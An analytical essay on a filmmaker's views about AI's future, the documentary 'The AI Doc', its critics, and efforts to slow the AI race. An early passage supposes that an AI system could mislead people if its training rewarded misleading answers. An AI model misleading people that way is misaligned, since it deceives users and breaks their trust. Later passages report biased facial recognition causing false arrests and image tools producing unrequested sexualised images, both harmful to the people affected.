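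A duller explanation is that the interviewer had asked the chatbot to say what it wanted, and its training on human writing included plenty of stories in which a machine turns out to have feelings. It could produce that question without having feelings or planning to impress Tyrell. Since a system with feelings might produce the same words, the question is almost no evidence of whether the chatbot has them.

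Tyrell does not separate sentience from manipulation here, but a system with no inner life could still mislead people if its training rewarded misleading answers. The danger could therefore arise before anyone knows whether AI can be sentient.

He also worries that AI could mislead people by mistake. He told POV Magazine that AI gets things mixed up and states them with great confidence, and that people who take in world news in five seconds accept whatever looks convincing.

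### "Fully an apocaloptimist"

Tyrell gave himself this label in March 2026, when he summed up his conclusions for Bui: "I believe in the technology, but I don't believe in the tech companies." A few months later he told Nielsen that his baseline was "quite anxious", "quite cynical" and negative. He joked that he only looks calm because he vibrates so much he appears still.

The two descriptions are compatible because the label expresses a belief about what is possible, which an anxious man can hold. He already expressed cynicism about the companies in the sentence he gave Bui. He would have to give up the label only if he became cynical about everyone, but he told Nielsen that he still believes in "collective good".

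The word "fully" is harder to accept. He was promoting a film with the label in its title, and he sounded less sure when he talked at greater length. He also says little about the half of the label that concerns the technology. In the two long podcasts, he names no large benefit that he expects from AI, and he told Mizelle he was trying to use it less. He gave Nielsen a reason other than distrust of the companies. Before using AI for something like polishing an email, he asks whether he can do it himself and whether he would be replacing his own thinking. Usually he can do it himself, so he does. The only use he could think of recommending was finding discount codes for online shops, and he said that no longer seemed to work.

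## Whether AI's course can be changed: Tyrell's answer and the objections to it

Tyrell expects AI to end up in almost everything people touch, but he thinks it is still undecided what it will do and whom it will serve. When Nielsen asked him on Info-Tech's podcast which popular story about AI he did not believe, he named inevitability. He described it as a kind of predestination, in which people evolved from apes and will now turn into digital beings or machines.

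Tyrell gave most of his reasons on Past Present Feature. If people could go back to the early days of fossil fuels, social media or the internet, he said, they would enforce some changes, "even just slight improvements". Each of these became harder to correct the longer people waited. AI is still in its early days, so he thinks now is the time to steer it towards helping more people, rather than mainly technology companies and billionaires.

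He also thinks small changes are enough if people make them soon. He compared this to bending a tree slightly so that it grows in another direction. One of the two men, apparently Tyrell, added that nobody has to turn the boat around completely, which may be impossible. A ship that turns by one degree is about a mile off its original course after 60 miles and about ten miles off after 600.

A change of course works only if it lasts, and companies often don't keep to theirs. Tremper told Nielsen about Deborah Raji, a researcher in the film who took part in a campaign against Amazon's facial recognition software. The software was bad at identifying people of colour and led to false arrests, and the campaign shamed Amazon into no longer licensing it to the police. Tremper said that Amazon then bought Ring, the doorbell-camera company, and could license that technology instead. In fact, Amazon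 bought Ring in 2018, before it stopped police use of its software in 2020. But he is right that a company can give way on one product and carry on with another, so campaigners may have to defend an early success for years.

Acting early is also difficult because people know least about a technology when it is easiest to change. Few of the first users of social media could have said which features would do the most harm. Tyrell does not discuss this problem. His comparison is a good reason to start early, but it gives little guidance on what to change.

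### Tremper's examples

Tyrell repeated Tremper's comparison with human cloning and credited him for it. Tremper accepts that one could call technological development in general inevitable, but he said societies decided not to clone soldiers or farm human organs even though countries have enormous incentives to do so. He thinks people can make the same kind of decision about how companies introduce AI.

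Tremper overstated the case when he said the technology had existed for 30 or 40 years. The first mammal cloned from an adult cell was Dolly, a sheep born in 1996. Cloning also offers ordinary customers little, whereas huge numbers of people already use AI and companies make money from it. The example refutes the claim that people can never refuse a powerful technology, but it is weak evidence that they will restrain AI.

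He also said that getting AI right would be significantly easier than removing leaded petrol from the world, which people managed to do. This example fits his argument less well because people corrected the mistake very late. Drivers began using leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021. This late success is encouraging for anyone who thinks AI is no longer at an early stage, but the century of lead poisoning before it also shows how much harm waiting can do.

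Tremper had two more practical suggestions. One, which came from an unnamed source, was to call lawmakers' offices. The source had asked one office how many callers it would take to put an issue in front of the lawmaker, and a staff member said that after about ten calls they would have to write it down and pass it on. Tremper concluded that a few hundred people could make a difference. That many could probably get a politician's attention, but getting a law passed against a well-funded industry takes much more.

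His other suggestion was a "latency tax" on social media companies, which would slow a company's pages slightly each time it broke the rules. Companies lose money and users when their sites are slow, and a bigger company would lose more. The tax could therefore answer Tyrell's complaint that rich companies simply pay their fines. Tremper said people were already talking with state attorneys general about how to write it into law.

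### Who should decide

Tyrell wants to make AI "more democratic", meaning that more than a few people should decide what it can do and what people use it for. He would accept starting in certain countries or communities before expanding. He said that people in different parts of the world need different things, and that resources would balance out according to those needs.

He did not describe how this would work, but one possible model is the digital democracy platforms that Audrey Tang built as Taiwan's first digital minister, which Kwan praised in his interview with Focus Features. The platforms used algorithms to find points on which people agreed, and lawmakers built trust by working on those first before moving to more divisive ones. A government could use something similar to ask citizens where they want AI in schools or hospitals.

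The harder problem is competition between countries. A community that decides how its own schools use AI still has no control over what a company in another country builds. If the danger comes from the race to build more powerful systems, a local experiment might improve life for the people in it without slowing the race. Tyrell's plan is better suited to harms that happen where people use AI, such as unwanted features or lost jobs.

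He does not think the companies' lead entitles them to make these decisions. He said their heavy consumption of resources "can be confused with power". He told Nielsen that people can collectively choose whom to give power to, but that this takes a lot of organisation, and there is so much noise that they hardly know where to direct their energy.

### His grounds for hope and his own habits

Tyrell told Nielsen that in 2023 AI seemed to be "barreling through", and that there seemed to be no way to stop it or get out of its way. Some of the film's interviewees reinforced that belief. By 2026 he could see efforts to change its direction producing results "in small ways". He mentioned the Creators Coalition on AI, which Kwan and Tremper work with, and other organisations. He admitted that so far they had mostly discussed directions and priorities.

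He is more encouraged that the general public has started to think about AI, which only people in the laboratories and their critics used to do. He believes most people want a happy and peaceful life and can "resist and redirect" when something threatens it. Audiences for the film have done some of this thinking about AI. Kwan recalled a screening for high-school students in Salt Lake City after which a heavy user of ChatGPT began to question how he used it. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that after a screening on 28 May, a university panel discussed who makes the decisions about AI and who benefits from them. People who attend such events are probably more interested in AI than most, so these examples are modest evidence of a wider change.

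Tyrell checks whether he can do a task himself before he uses AI, unless he is in a hurry. He worries that relying on AI out of laziness would stop people from developing in their craft or in how they communicate with others.

He also told Mizelle that he votes with his dollars by choosing one company's chatbot over another's, if he uses one at all. Roher similarly told Bui that he gives his money to companies that share his values and votes for politicians who are proactive about AI.

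Tremper thinks customers have already shown that this can work. By his account, Anthropic refused demands from the US Department of War, OpenAI took over the contracts, and a million and a half people cancelled their paid ChatGPT subscriptions. Altman then changed course, "at least verbally". At $20 a month, those subscriptions would be worth $360 million a year. But Tyrell's two habits conflict here, because someone who avoids chatbots has no subscription to cancel.

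His third habit is to resist the pressure to speed up. He told POV Magazine that people need to find a way to slow down, and he told Nielsen that he is working to resist a culture of "over optimization". He goes at his own pace and does not think it is the wrong one. He conceded that someone who does this may end up poor, though more balanced. Many people cannot take that risk, especially employees whose managers expect them to work faster with AI. Tyrell's habits are a reasonable way to live with AI, but they would affect its course only if a great many people could afford to copy them.

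### Whether the companies can steer AI

Tyrell believes in the technology but not in the companies, and he saw some reasons for distrust while watching Roher interview Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. He told Mizelle that the atmosphere was different from the other interviews, like "punching up a weight class". He said the executives chose their words like people on trial, though he was wary of the comparison. He also noticed "some freeze outs and some misdirections", and tactics for gaining more control of the conversation while appearing open.

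Some of this may have an innocent explanation, since one careless sentence from a chief executive can cause legal trouble. Tyrell was watching by video link, and he did not give an example of a question that anyone dodged. But Roher, who was in the room, was also unimpressed. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he called Altman a genius communicator whose views on how companies are releasing AI were "insufficient". Amodei talked about the industry as if it were a high school full of children he liked and disliked. Roher preferred Hassabis, whom he found thoughtful and humble. Roher told Engadget that company heads "don't have clarity" themselves and cannot make anyone feel better.

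The team did not get to test Musk in this way. Roher, like Tyrell, says that Musk agreed and then "ghosted" them, and Screen Daily reports that he agreed before changing his mind, so Silverstein's statement that Musk declined looks like a simplification. Tyrell recalled seeing Musk on the news with Donald Trump while the team waited.

Valerie Veatch, who directed *Ghost in the Machine*, objects to giving technology leaders a platform at all. She began her film after joining a volunteer group of artists testing a large AI company's image tools. The tools produced racially biased images and sexualised pictures of women that nobody had asked for. When she raised this, she was told that engineers do not prioritise social issues. In Filmmaker's *We Will Be Passing Out Little NOT AI Buttons to Our Audiences*, she said that technology leaders already fill the newspapers and that she "wouldn't trust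 a story that featured their voices". She said that films that include them end by letting "the boys keep building their toys".

She told Documentary Magazine that films critical of technology struggle to get funding, which she thinks favours that ending. She went further in *What’s happening is horrifying*, an interview with O'Sullivan (2026), answering a comparison with Roher's film by contrasting "being in the pocket of Big Tech" with being an independent voice. She offered no evidence there that an AI company had paid for *The AI Doc* or influenced it. Tyrell says Focus Features had "a very light touch" and did not try to change the film into something else. This partly answers the worry about funding, but it does not show whether the filmmakers went easy on the executives in return for access.

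The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru appear in both documentaries and prefer Veatch's. O'Sullivan quotes Bender as saying that Roher lets "some of the most unhinged people in this space" push him around with their imaginings. Gebru rejected *The AI Doc* and said its makers had used her and others "like chocolate chips", which Veatch took to mean that they had sprinkled in some diversity.

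Several reviewers thought the interviews were too soft. Screen Daily called the film "toothless" because Roher seemed willing to accept whatever his speakers said. It found the optimists' case largely a sales pitch, though it thought Altman was sharper and more nuanced than the film's other advocates of AI. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* complained that the arguments for AI came from untrustworthy sources and that inviting viewers to work everything out for themselves was a polite way to avoid responsibility. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* also quoted a complaint that Roher treated his subjects too gently, but its own objection was that the "doomers" had too much influence on the film.

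Of the filmmakers, Kwan comes closest to replying to these objections. He told Focus Features that the team needed voices "from the critics to the CEOs" so viewers could see where they agree as well as where they differ. He wanted the film to tell people how to think about AI without telling them what to do. Roher told Bui he was glad other AI documentaries were coming out. Some critics liked the approach. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on RogerEbert.com, said the best thing about the film was that it tried to start a conversation more than to draw conclusions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, judged it "about as good as it could realistically have been, in most ways", though he thought Roher got "somewhat fooled".

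Kwan has a good answer to Veatch's objection but not to Screen Daily's. A film about why companies are racing has good reason to let the people in charge explain themselves, and viewers can learn something even from a bad explanation. Mizelle said he sensed the executives' tactics while watching. But if Tyrell noticed freeze-outs and misdirections, the film could have pointed them out to viewers who missed them. The filmmakers could settle much of this dispute by publishing the three interviews in full, which would show what Roher asked, what the executives avoided and what the editors cut.

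Despite this dispute, Veatch shares Tyrell's view that AI's course can be changed, calling it "not inevitable". She also quotes a speaker in her film who advises people to ask, "Why does this need AI?", which is close to Tyrell's question about doing a task himself. They differ over what to do next. Veatch rejects generative AI as a creative tool, while Tyrell hopes people can redirect AI. Tremper gave a reason for Tyrell's approach when he said that if the public simply hates all AI, no company has an incentive to build an ethical version.

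### Whether progress will taper off

Tyrell predicts that limited resources will make AI's progress taper off. That is hard to dispute over the very long run, but developers can delay the slowdown by getting more from the same chips and electricity.

Late in 2026 there were signs of shortages but not of a slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reported that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, even though slow grid connections and shortages of memory and power equipment are holding them back. Doubling in five years would mean growth of about 15 per cent a year.

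AI also produced strong results in mathematics that autumn. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) described AI-written proofs, from Anthropic and then OpenAI, that VP ≠ VNP. The question, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

Tyrell set no date, so none of this refutes him, but it suggests that people should not count on scarcity to slow AI soon. He would have a stronger case if new systems improved less and less over several years while companies kept adding chips and power. If systems kept improving at the same rate after the supply of chips and power levelled off, he would probably be wrong about what limits them.

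### Whether public pressure can slow the race

Roher's example of successful public pressure is Sora. He told Engadget that OpenAI withdrew it only after public condemnation, and he replied "Collective action matters" to people who say everyone is doomed. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* also cites Microsoft's plans to pull back on some AI features in Windows 11, but notes that OpenAI may have closed Sora because it cost so much. Even if public pressure worked, a company can drop an unpopular product and keep developing more powerful systems.

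Events in September 2026 were closer to what Tyrell had hoped for. Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On 29 September companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

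Tyrell could fairly take this as a sign that the race can still be controlled, since the executives running it were now asking to slow down. It is less clear that the public brought this about. The executives may have been frightened by their own systems, or may have wanted rules that would also bind their competitors. Because Tyrell distrusts the companies, he also has reason to be careful with their voluntary promises. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a profitable model because an auditor objected, or a law, passed after voters demanded it, that made all the companies wait.
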